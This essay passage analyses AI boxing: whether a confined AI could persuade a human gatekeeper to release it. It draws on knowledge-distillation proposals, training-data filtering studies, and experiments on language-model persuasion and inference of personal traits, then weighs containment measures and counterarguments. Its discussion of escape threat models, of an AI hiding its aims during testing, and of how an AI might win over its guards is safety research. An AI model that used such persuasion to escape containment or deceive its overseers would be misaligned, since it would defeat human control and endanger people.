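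That claim is weaker than zero leakage and more believable. It covers only a single computation with fixed inputs. If the builders adjust the training after seeing the results and start again, their adjustments are new inputs that reflect what they want, as Chalmers noticed about selection. The claim also holds only if the training data contains no hints about virology. Treutlein and colleagues found that a model can sometimes piece together a withheld fact from scattered evidence, so leaving out the virology textbooks may not be enough.

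### Separating learning from knowledge

Drexler, whose early proposal for confinement Vinge had criticized, took a different approach in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He argues that people confuse the ability to learn with what someone has learned. An infant, for example, is intelligent but can't do an adult's work. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity combines the two. Drexler uses "superintelligence" for both a superhuman ability to learn and the skills that result from it, but insists on distinguishing between them.

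A system can be far better at learning than people and still know nothing about them, because nobody has taught it. This matters for premise 1 of the boxing argument.

Drexler's method begins with an advanced AI that can improve other AI systems. Its operators ask it to rewrite an AI, possibly itself, in the smallest form that can still learn a broad range of subjects from suitable lessons. The measure of size is minimum description length (MDL). The rewrite tends to leave out whatever the new system can easily learn later, because including it would add to the size. Vocabulary is Drexler's clearest example, since a dictionary is large and a good learner can learn its contents quickly.

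Once vocabulary has gone, the system can't get it back by thinking. Suppose it had a list of 5,000 English words and a separate list of their 5,000 meanings, but no text showing how people use them. There are 5,000! ways to match the lists, so finding the right one would take about

log₂(5,000!) ≈ 54,000 bits

of information. Drexler makes the same point with a joke, asking whether a guesser would arrive at the dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec. He extends it to history, most of biology and even chemistry, which depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. He expects the distilled learner to retain only knowledge of the kind found in mathematics, logic and computer science.

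The operators then teach each copy of the learner one specialty and record everything they teach it. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. They can also start every task from the same saved copy, so a specialist never accumulates hints from one task to the next. Armstrong recommended the same resetting for oracles, but Drexler's specialist knows very little to begin with.

Narrow specialist programs can't do much alone, so Drexler combines them. In his engineering system, one program chats and sketches with the user to turn their wishes into drawings and tables. A second program converts these into a purely physical description of the problem, and other specialists generate designs and test them in simulation. The program that talks to the user can use human language but plays no part in the engineering, which is done by programs that never receive natural-language input.

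In the thought experiment, the extraordinarily intelligent system is also the one that talks to the gatekeeper. Drexler's design separates the intelligence from the conversation, which seems to be its most useful contribution to the argument. A chat program of ordinary ability might still persuade someone, but the premise that the system is far more capable than people would no longer apply.

Drexler thinks operators can sometimes put clear bounds on what a specialist could infer, but that these bounds may be extraordinarily hard to judge if the specialist is given samples of everyday knowledge. He also warns that combining safe specialists could produce dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out steps toward a goal, and he sees no sharp boundary between them.

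The AI that does the distilling is also already very capable, and its operators don't understand how it works. Drexler assumes that they begin early enough to use a saved version that isn't yet working against them. If they begin too late, they can't trust the AI to build a trustworthy system.

### Removing a subject from the training data

No superintelligence exists to distill, but researchers can test whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject when they remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran this test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), focusing on models that anyone can download and modify. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

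The researchers studied biology that overlaps with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a published set of questions about harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to read the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

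The questions were multiple-choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

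The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed. Ordinary training on encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression in those other models but taught the filtered ones nothing about the missing biology, which suggests that the filtered models did not have the knowledge at all.

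The retraining attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues write that it wasn't very large in absolute terms. Someone with more time and good material could go further than this test did. The researchers think getting good material may be the main obstacle, since their dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

It was much easier to supply the knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and showed the models the abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well because they could read the abstract, even though they hadn't learned the subject. Similarly, if a boxed system's builders filter out a subject and the gatekeeper then pastes in an article about it, the system might have that knowledge for the rest of the conversation.

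A separate technique that disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But none of the defenses tested withstood further training combined with the abstracts.

The researchers also tried teaching false biology, which bears on Cannell's idea of falsifying the scientific record. They had another AI rewrite the documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents were too inconsistent to create a coherent set of wrong beliefs, and that they drew the models' attention to the topic. A falsified world would need errors that were consistent across everything its inhabitants might read.

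The study does not show how filtering would work on the most capable systems. Its models were small, weaker than other models of their size, and not trained for conversation. O'Brien and colleagues report that an earlier project by Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions with models of at most 500 million parameters. They also note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data without saying exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

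### Virology and guilt

Filtering worked on this biology partly because documents about it are easy to recognize by their technical terms, which seldom appear elsewhere. A model that isn't trained on those documents has few other chances to learn the facts.

Knowledge of people is spread much more widely. Suppose a filter flagged every document that contained two of the words "promise," "afraid," "sorry," "trust" and "hope." It would catch most novels and many letters, news reports and product reviews, but it would still miss a story that showed a frightened person without using any of those words. Even a scientific paper shows that its writers thank their colleagues, worry about criticism and need money. To remove all this knowledge, the builders would have to remove almost everything people write to one another.

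O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up from many sources and show without exact knowledge. Other teams had filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior. Nobody in these experiments tried to remove the ability to persuade. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, persuasion probably belongs with the tendencies, because a model can write a reassuring letter with only a general sense of what reassures people, whereas it needs exact information to answer a question about a virus.

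A builder who wanted a system ignorant of people could train it only on material such as formal mathematics, uncommented code and simulated physics. That is close to the data davidad's condition allows, and a system trained on it would not be a language model in the usual sense.

### What ignorance costs

The 2022 post about easy boxing claims that its method has "no performance penalty." A reader objected that useful work depends on the particular world where it is done. To design a faster computer chip, for example, an AI has to know how current factories work, what tools are available and what customers want. A fully capable AI could also buy land for the factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Hardly any of this would be the same for octopuses under different laws of physics. The post's writer agreed that this might be a big concern, but thought it worth finding out how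 far builders could take the method.

davidad had claimed something narrower about performance. He thought that a laboratory could make training deterministic without noticeably slowing it down. That may well be true, but a Go program that trains at full speed still can't design a factory.

Three imaginary systems, all superhuman at their work, show how the cost varies.

| | Go player | Theorem prover | Medical researcher |
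|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Its own games | Axioms and formal proofs | Papers, patient records and trial results |
| Knows about people | Almost nothing | A little, from what they chose to prove | A great deal |
| Knows about the outside world | The rules of one game | Very little, unless its problems describe real things | Bodies, drugs, hospitals and laws |
| Provides | Good moves | Proofs that a simple program can check | Treatments that people have to test |

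The Go player can be as intelligent as anyone likes without becoming persuasive, because its only output is a position on a board and it has no knowledge that the position means anything to anyone. The same limits that make it safe also mean that its builders can use it only for Go.

The theorem prover loses less usefulness by being kept ignorant of the world. Mathematics holds in every universe, so the prover can in principle develop all of it from axioms. In practice its builders would probably want to give it existing proofs, with names and comments removed. The selection would reveal which problems interest them, and a task about the security of a particular chip would reveal something about the chip. They can limit how much of this information it accumulates by restarting it after each task, as Drexler suggests.

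The prover has another advantage that doesn't depend on its ignorance. A small, reliable program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the prover or even read what it writes. The prover could help make software more secure or settle open questions in mathematics. But somebody else has to turn a practical problem into a formal statement, and many problems, such as how to reduce deaths from heart disease, don't have one.

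The medical researcher can't do its job without learning about people. To design a trial, it has to know that patients forget their pills, drop out when they lose hope and tell doctors what the doctors want to hear. It has to read papers in human languages and understand what hospitals can afford and what regulators will allow. Some of the work can go to specialized systems kept ignorant of people. A system that predicts how molecules fit together might need only physics and chemistry, though Bostrom would point out that even a peptide database is evidence about the chemists. But a system or person that understands patients still has to choose which molecule to try on which patients.

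The medical researcher is also the only one of the three with much to offer a gatekeeper. Chalmers imagined an AI that describes the diseases it could cure if somebody let it out. Neither the Go player nor the theorem prover could make that offer, and the theorem prover doesn't know that anyone is ill. The medical researcher knows that it might save many lives and how much that would matter to the person reading its messages.

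## What do present systems know about people, and does it help them persuade?

Of the three imaginary systems, the medical researcher is the closest to the AI that people use today. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and answer questions. In training, it processes more letters, quarrels, apologies and sales pitches than anyone could read in a lifetime. Vinge and Yudkowsky assumed that the confined system understood people, while Chalmers and Bostrom argued that a system might come to understand them from scraps of information. A language model gets much of that understanding from its training, whether or not its developers intend it, because it learns about people as it learns language.

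### Before the first message

Training gives a model some knowledge of four of the five kinds that premise 4 may require. The model learns about people in general, and about the outside world up to the date when its training text ends. It also learns something about its own construction and situation from text about AI. Training can't tell it whether the machine it now runs on has a network connection, or what its operators plan to do with it. It depends on its instructions, the conversation and any tools it has for that information.

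Present systems usually lack knowledge of the particular gatekeeper. A model's training data may include a good deal by and about a famous scientist, but if Marta has published nothing, the model starts with only what is true of most people who guard computers.

Some early evidence that models had learned something about other minds came from a test psychologists use with children. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, its researcher Michal Kosinski gave versions of the test to OpenAI's models. In one, a person sees a closed candy box that contains pencils, and the model has to predict what the person expects to find. The earliest models did poorly, but GPT-3.5 got 85% of the tasks right and GPT-4 nearly 90%, about as well as a seven-year-old. These tests are famous, so a model may partly have remembered how such stories go, as the model that recognized Einstein's equation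 did.

A model can also have knowledge and fail to use it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a machine and had to say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers' instructions gave it a humanlike persona. Without those instructions, the figure was only 36%, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. One of the researchers, Bergen, said the models could appear human-like but perhaps had less of "the ability to figure out what it would take." A boxed system trying to get out would have nobody to write helpful instructions for it. A far more capable system could presumably write its own, but having read a great deal doesn't guarantee that ability.

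### Reading a stranger

A model that knows nothing about Marta can still learn about her from what she writes. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models can infer about strangers from their Reddit posts. The researchers looked for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, in 520 profiles with about 11 comments each. They then gave only the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

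In one example comment, which the researchers made up to protect real users, the writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn." GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn. Software that removes place names wouldn't have prevented this, because the comment doesn't contain any. When Staab and colleagues ran such software over the real comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to about 55%.

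The 85.5% covers only the guesses the researchers could score, which were those where they had found an answer themselves. They recorded 1,184 answers out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 profiles), or 28%. They had also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details, so the figure isn't the chance that a model will guess any given fact about a stranger. Marta's messages about the plots of old novels might contain no clue to her income, and by the data-processing inequality GPT-4 could then learn nothing about it from them.

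A system can also try to learn about people by asking them questions. Staab and colleagues thought it would be unethical to test this on real people, so they had GPT-4 play both parts. One copy acted as a user with a made-up profile and instructions not to reveal private facts. The other acted as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Over 224 runs, the companion guessed right 59.2% of the time. A real gatekeeper might reveal more or less than GPT-4 did as the user.

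These are the kinds of facts a census collects. Knowing how trusting or conscientious a guard is would probably be more useful for persuading them, but models are worse at judging that. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model interviewed people and scored them on the "Big Five," a standard set of personality traits. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58, so they accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. An earlier study of Facebook posts found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. The interview may have done better because the model could follow up on unclear answers.

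*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports weaker results for single questions. For whether someone "tends to find fault with others," one model's guesses correlated with people's own answers at 0.17, and another's at −0.06, which is useless. People seldom sound critical unless somebody prompts them to. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, notes that most of the evidence on inferring personal facts comes from social media. A guard's working messages are likely to be drier than social media posts or transcribed speech.

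It isn't clear how much a persuader needs to know about people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares persuaders who can see what the other person wants with persuaders who have to find out. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want.) If its title is right, a model can persuade people without first working out what they think. Yudkowsky's second speaker and most later writers instead imagined an AI that studies its guard and finds the guard's weak point.

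### Debates with and without personal data

If knowing about the listener matters, giving an AI some facts about the listener should make it more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people in the United States, who held 600 ten-minute online debates on propositions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

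When GPT-4 had personal data about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with it were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than with a human opponent who had no such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a participant had a 30% chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the chance after debating GPT-4 with the data would be about 44%.

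GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%, so it may have been no more persuasive than a person. Human opponents who received the data were slightly less persuasive than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

The experiment leaves open whether GPT-4 gained anything from knowing about its opponent. GPT-4 clearly beat people when it had the personal data and didn't clearly beat them without it, but two results can fall on either side of a statistical threshold without differing much from each other. Testing whether the data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with the data directly against GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant, with *P* = 0.04, where *P* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the data had no effect. In September, *Author Correction*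 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and changed the figure to 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%.

On the ten topics where people's opinions tend to be strongest, which are closer to a guard's situation, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds by 64.2% compared with a human opponent, but the interval ran from −14.7% to 216.1%. These topics made up only a third of the debates, too few to show whether strong opinions offer any protection.

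### Facts and profiles

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a large enough sample to detect much smaller effects. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

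They tried three ways of tailoring the argument to the participant. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it to the model's instructions. The second was to train the models on earlier conversations together with details of the people in them. The third was to train another model to pick, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point.

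A simple instruction to provide facts and evidence produced a larger gain. Models with that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models did worse than the 8.3-point baseline when told to use either of two methods that depend on understanding the individual: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking people about their experiences and listening without judgment.

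Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to give information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Telling a model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims.

These results look hard to reconcile with the original report by Salvi and colleagues, and earlier research was also divided. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) summarized three earlier studies. One found no significant gain from giving GPT-4 demographic and political data, another found that tailored messages were significantly more influential, and a third found that fitting political ads to personality helped slightly.

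Since the correction, there is much less disagreement to explain. The interval for the benefit of personal data in the debates includes no gain, a small gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, and a very large gain. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, too few to distinguish these possibilities.

The two designs may also have produced a real difference in results. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. It had no room to present many facts and few chances to learn about its opponent, so knowing the person's age and politics might have helped it choose its one argument well. The researchers suspected something similar, because GPT-4's writing style hardly changed when it had the data. In the larger study, the models exchanged about seven rounds of messages with each participant. They could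 answer people's actual objections, so they may have learned little from a profile that they couldn't learn from the conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an experiment that varied both message length and access to a profile could test it.

The larger study also compared conversations with a single 200-word message. Conversations were 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% with another. Some of that advantage may come from what the model learns about the person during the conversation, which no "personalization" condition would measure, and some may come from the extra text.

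None of these profiles contained what Ra knew about datawitch after living with her. The results show that a few demographic facts and a paragraph of opinion make a system little more persuasive in a conversation about politics, but years of private messages might help much more.

### Champions and canvassers

Comparing AI with human experts gives a better idea of how strong these effects are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. The researchers paid the humans, offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

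| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
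| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. (The last lead in the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own study, while the others come from all three studies together.)

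A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only by about half as much.

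The AI's lead over experts seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. The constraint changed length and speed together, and the researchers can't say why more claims persuade people. A long list of reasons may impress people by its length, or it may be more likely to include the one reason a particular person cares about. If the second explanation is right, the AI can persuade someone without knowing which reason matters to them, because it can quickly offer many.

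General knowledge about people still matters. Even at human speed, the AI matched debaters who had spent years learning what audiences find convincing. But every model in these experiments had learned from human writing, so the results can't show how a system without that background would do. A system trained only on Go or formal proofs would lack facts about housing policy as well as knowledge of people. The language models drew heavily on knowledge of the outside world, which usually gets less attention in the boxing argument than psychology does.

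The fourth study measured an action, giving to charity. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so much of the difference came from larger gifts.

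### From an opinion to a release

A gatekeeper has decided beforehand to refuse an AI that he knows is trying to get out. The participants in these experiments had made no such decision. Many had an opinion about a policy, but they had not promised anyone that they would keep it, and they lost nothing by changing it. Donating was a real action, but it cost at most a pound, and few people would have already decided not to give money to help children.

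An average change of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little, rather than that 13 people in 100 changed sides, and a guard who becomes slightly more sympathetic still keeps the box shut. Hackenburg and colleagues also report a measure closer to a change of mind. Among participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. This is a large effect for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but 48% isn't an estimate of the chance that a guard gives in.

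Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Telling them might not have made much difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who thought they had faced an AI moved further toward their opponent's side, though they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. These experiments didn't give participants the more specific warning a guard has, that this AI is trying to get something from him and may say whatever would work.

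Training might help the guard a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Experience with the system might also help. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed an AI's advice less often over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable. A guard who works with a system for months would have time to catch it in an error, if it made any that he could check.

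The effects of a conversation also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This matters for an election campaign, which needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, but it matters less for AI boxing, because a gatekeeper has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box.

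Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models permitted to lie could substantially increase people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the increase. Correcting a guard's beliefs after he has released the system wouldn't put it back in the box, but a compulsory delay before he acts could allow the correction to reach him in time.

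A real case comes closer to the gatekeeper's position in some ways. In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that he became convinced during their conversations that the model was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine then went public. Nobody had instructed LaMDA to persuade him of anything. The case shows that a technically trained employee can come to side with a system he was assigned to test, and can accept personal consequences for it. But unlike the gatekeeper, Lemoine hadn't been warned to expect this or committed himself to resisting it, and speaking to the press is a much less serious step than releasing a model. One case among all the people who have tested language models is also very weak evidence of how often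 this happens.

The most direct evidence would come from playing the box game with a language model as the AI and a person as the gatekeeper, but no controlled series of such games appears to have been published. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) examines persuasion between language models in a social hierarchy. A model giving in to another model is weak evidence of how a human guard would respond, because the guard has different weaknesses and could lose their job.

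### A study that would come closer

Researchers could narrow this gap without building anything dangerous, but the guards would need a real reason to refuse. Suppose each guard names a charity, which receives £50 only if the guard keeps a virtual box shut through five half-hour conversations over two weeks. The guards know that they are talking to an AI whose task is to get released, and that opening the box costs their charity the money. As in Yudkowsky's game, a release counts only if it is deliberate. The researchers record each guard's decision immediately and ask again the next day, which would show how much a night's delay helps.

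At least one study has used commitments that people already had. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants supplied a real decision from their own lives as the topic of conversation, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

The study would assign guards at random to five groups:

- an AI that makes no attempt to get out, to count the guards who open the box from boredom or curiosity
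- a skilled human persuader
- an AI that knows nothing about the guard
- an AI with the guard's answers to a short survey
- an AI with a large sample of the guard's own writing, shared with consent

The last three groups would test whether knowledge of the particular gatekeeper affects whether they release the system. The role-played games and the opinion experiments both leave this unclear. People outside the team could read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, so they wouldn't have to rely on the players' accounts of what happened.

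If the AI without information got out in 5% of games and the AI with the guard's writing got out in 10%, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 431

guards in each group. That makes about 2,150 in all, fewer than a third of the number who took part in the 2026 persuasion experiments. The charities would receive at most about £108,000. A result with no releases would be informative too. If 300 guards all kept the box shut, the researchers could be 95% confident that the release rate for guards like these was below about 1%.

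A separate experiment could test how general knowledge of people affects persuasion by comparing talkie with its counterpart trained on the modern web. If both persuaded present-day participants equally well on topics that don't depend on recent facts, builders would have little reason to think that withholding knowledge of the modern world makes a system less persuasive. Neither model is capable enough to play the boxed AI well, so the researchers would do better to start by testing whether the models can change participants' opinions than by running the boxing experiment.

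Even in the main study, the guards would be protecting only £50 of somebody else's money. Researchers can't ethically convince people that opening a box would endanger everyone, so some of the pretense of the role-played games would remain. The volunteers would also face a present-day model, whereas the thought experiment is about a far more capable system.

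## Does the argument show that no containment can work?

Suppose a boxed system starts with all the knowledge it could use. Its builders have given it a full record of Marta's life, everything psychologists have learned, and the plans of the building and of its own hardware. It no longer has to infer anything from a table of measurements or the wording of a question. People often run together three conclusions about such a system:

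- It could persuade some gatekeepers.
- It could persuade any gatekeeper.
- It would defeat every form of containment.

The claim that the system could persuade some gatekeepers requires little beyond the system's knowledge of them, a reason to try, and guards who can be persuaded. Such guards probably exist, since several people have let a human player out of a pretend box, even though that player knew much less about them than this system knows about Marta.

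That is already enough to worry a laboratory that can't tell which guards are persuadable. If 2% of candidates are, and the laboratory employs 20 guards who can each open the box alone, the chance that it has hired at least one persuadable guard is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The claim about any gatekeeper needs the further premise that, for every possible gatekeeper, the system could write something, through the channel and in the time it has, that would make that person open the box. Complete knowledge doesn't guarantee that such a message exists. A chess player who could foresee every line of play still couldn't force a win from a lost position. Similarly, if nothing the system could write would persuade Marta, a system that knew everything about her would know this but still couldn't get her to open the box.

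The boxing argument shows that every form of containment fails only if we also assume that the system wants to leave and that every container includes someone who reads the system's messages and can let it out. A container without such a person would have to fail in another way, such as a technical breach, and the argument gives no reason to expect such a failure.

### Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the premise of unlimited persuasion in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking knows a lot about how cats behave and could devote his career to studying it, but he still can't talk the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go.

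Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, because a new AI, having no body, would also have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Albert Einstein could have grabbed his cat, but then the outcome would have depended on his strength and the cat's claws rather than intelligence. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who set out in trucks in the 1930s to kill emus and failed.

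The example is well aimed because Hawking already has the knowledge. What he lacks is anything he could say that would work.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute that supported Yudkowsky's work, replies that people, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone with only a text channel can persuade or hire them. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it shows only that people are easier to persuade than cats, and the boxing argument needs more than that. Many people have something that no argument would get them to do, and a laboratory could look for guards who feel that way about opening the box.

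MIRI also replies that an AI doesn't need a body, because with an internet connection it could trade stocks, rent computers and hire people to do physical tasks. That may be true of a connected system, but boxing is meant to prevent that connection, so Cegłowski's point about bodies still applies to a boxed AI.

The response's better answer to the example of Einstein's cat is that Einstein could train it with rewards if he had time. Similarly, a guard who has received useful answers every day for a year may come to trust the system without hearing any remarkable argument. On the emu example, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side, as they did when people moved from clubbing rats to poisoning them. But this assumes that the more intelligent side remembers the earlier encounters. If the builders restore the system to the same saved state every morning, as Armstrong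 recommended for oracles, only the guard gains experience.

Cegłowski also suggested that an AI far more intelligent than us might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This is a doubt about the knowledge assumption, since a system with a complete account of Marta's psychology wouldn't have that problem. The doubt seemed stronger in 2016 than it does now that language models learn from human writing.

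### Discounting a good argument

A gatekeeper could use an idea from the same talk, which Cegłowski directed against believers in AI risk. Visitors in strange robes come to your door and argue for an hour that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can reject their case even if you can't fault it, because you know from everything else about them, such as their robes and their remote compound, that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski also described an essay by the writer Scott Alexander, who as a young man had been convinced by one crackpot history after another. Because the histories contradicted each other, Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgment.

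A guard could reason in the same way about a brilliant case for opening the box. Let *S* mean that release would be safe and *A* that the system has produced a convincing argument for it. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(*S* | *A*) / *P*(not *S* | *A*) = [*P*(*S*) / *P*(not *S*)] × [*P*(*A* | *S*) / *P*(*A* | not *S*)].

If the system is so capable that it would produce a convincing argument 99% of the time whether or not release was safe, hearing one should leave the guard exactly as worried as before. Greater persuasive skill makes the argument weaker evidence that release is safe, so a guard has less reason to listen to the system if they believe the thought experiment.

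However, the guard has to keep to this policy even while feeling convinced, and the system can argue that today is an exception. The policy also makes the guard refuse when release would be right. A laboratory could accept those refusals if it left the decision about release to other people, who relied on tests and never read the system's arguments for release.

In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher raised a more general worry: if good behavior can't count as evidence that an AI is safe, perhaps nothing can. He was discussing Bostrom's warning that an AI might behave well during testing only because it was hiding its aims. Danaher compared this warning to the skeptical theists' claim that God may have good reasons, which people can't grasp, for allowing terrible suffering. He thought this problem might reduce Bostrom's warning to absurdity, or else give people another reason to share the alarm.

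Yudkowsky's second speaker similarly appeals to words that only a better mind could find. Someone who reasons this way can dismiss any number of refusals, because an even better mind might have persuaded the guards.

Defenders can reply that people can study an AI in ways they can't study God. People can copy it, run it again from the same state and examine its internal processing. They can also measure how persuasive each generation of systems is, and current systems are already more persuasive than expert debaters on policy questions. That makes the claim testable for systems up to the present level. For systems beyond that level, appealing to what a better mind might find supports neither side, because a better mind might also find that nothing would work on Marta.

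### Changing the channel and the gatekeeper

Builders can also alter the simple arrangement in premise 3, in which one person reads the system's messages, answers them and can release it.

They could make the output one-way, so that the system prints its work and nobody types anything back. Even if it knew everything about Marta on the day they sealed it in, it would never find out how she had reacted to its first paragraph. Its readers also couldn't ask it what the third step meant. A stricter version limits the system to a few multiple-choice answers. *The AGI Containment Problem* calls this an effective way to stop a system from talking its way out, but says it would severely reduce the system's usefulness and make it harder to study.

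They could require several people to agree. If each of three guards had a 20% chance of giving in, and their decisions were independent, all three would agree to open the box with a probability of

0.2³ = 0.8%.

If any one guard could open the box alone, the probability of release would be 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, so adding guards helps only when the rules require them all to agree. Their decisions wouldn't really be independent, because the guards would read the same messages and talk to each other, and a guard who had changed sides could try to persuade the other two. In the worst case, the three would always decide alike, and the probability would be 20% again even if they all had to agree. The laboratory could make their decisions more independent by keeping the guards apart and having them read on different days. The main drawbacks are extra wages and delay.

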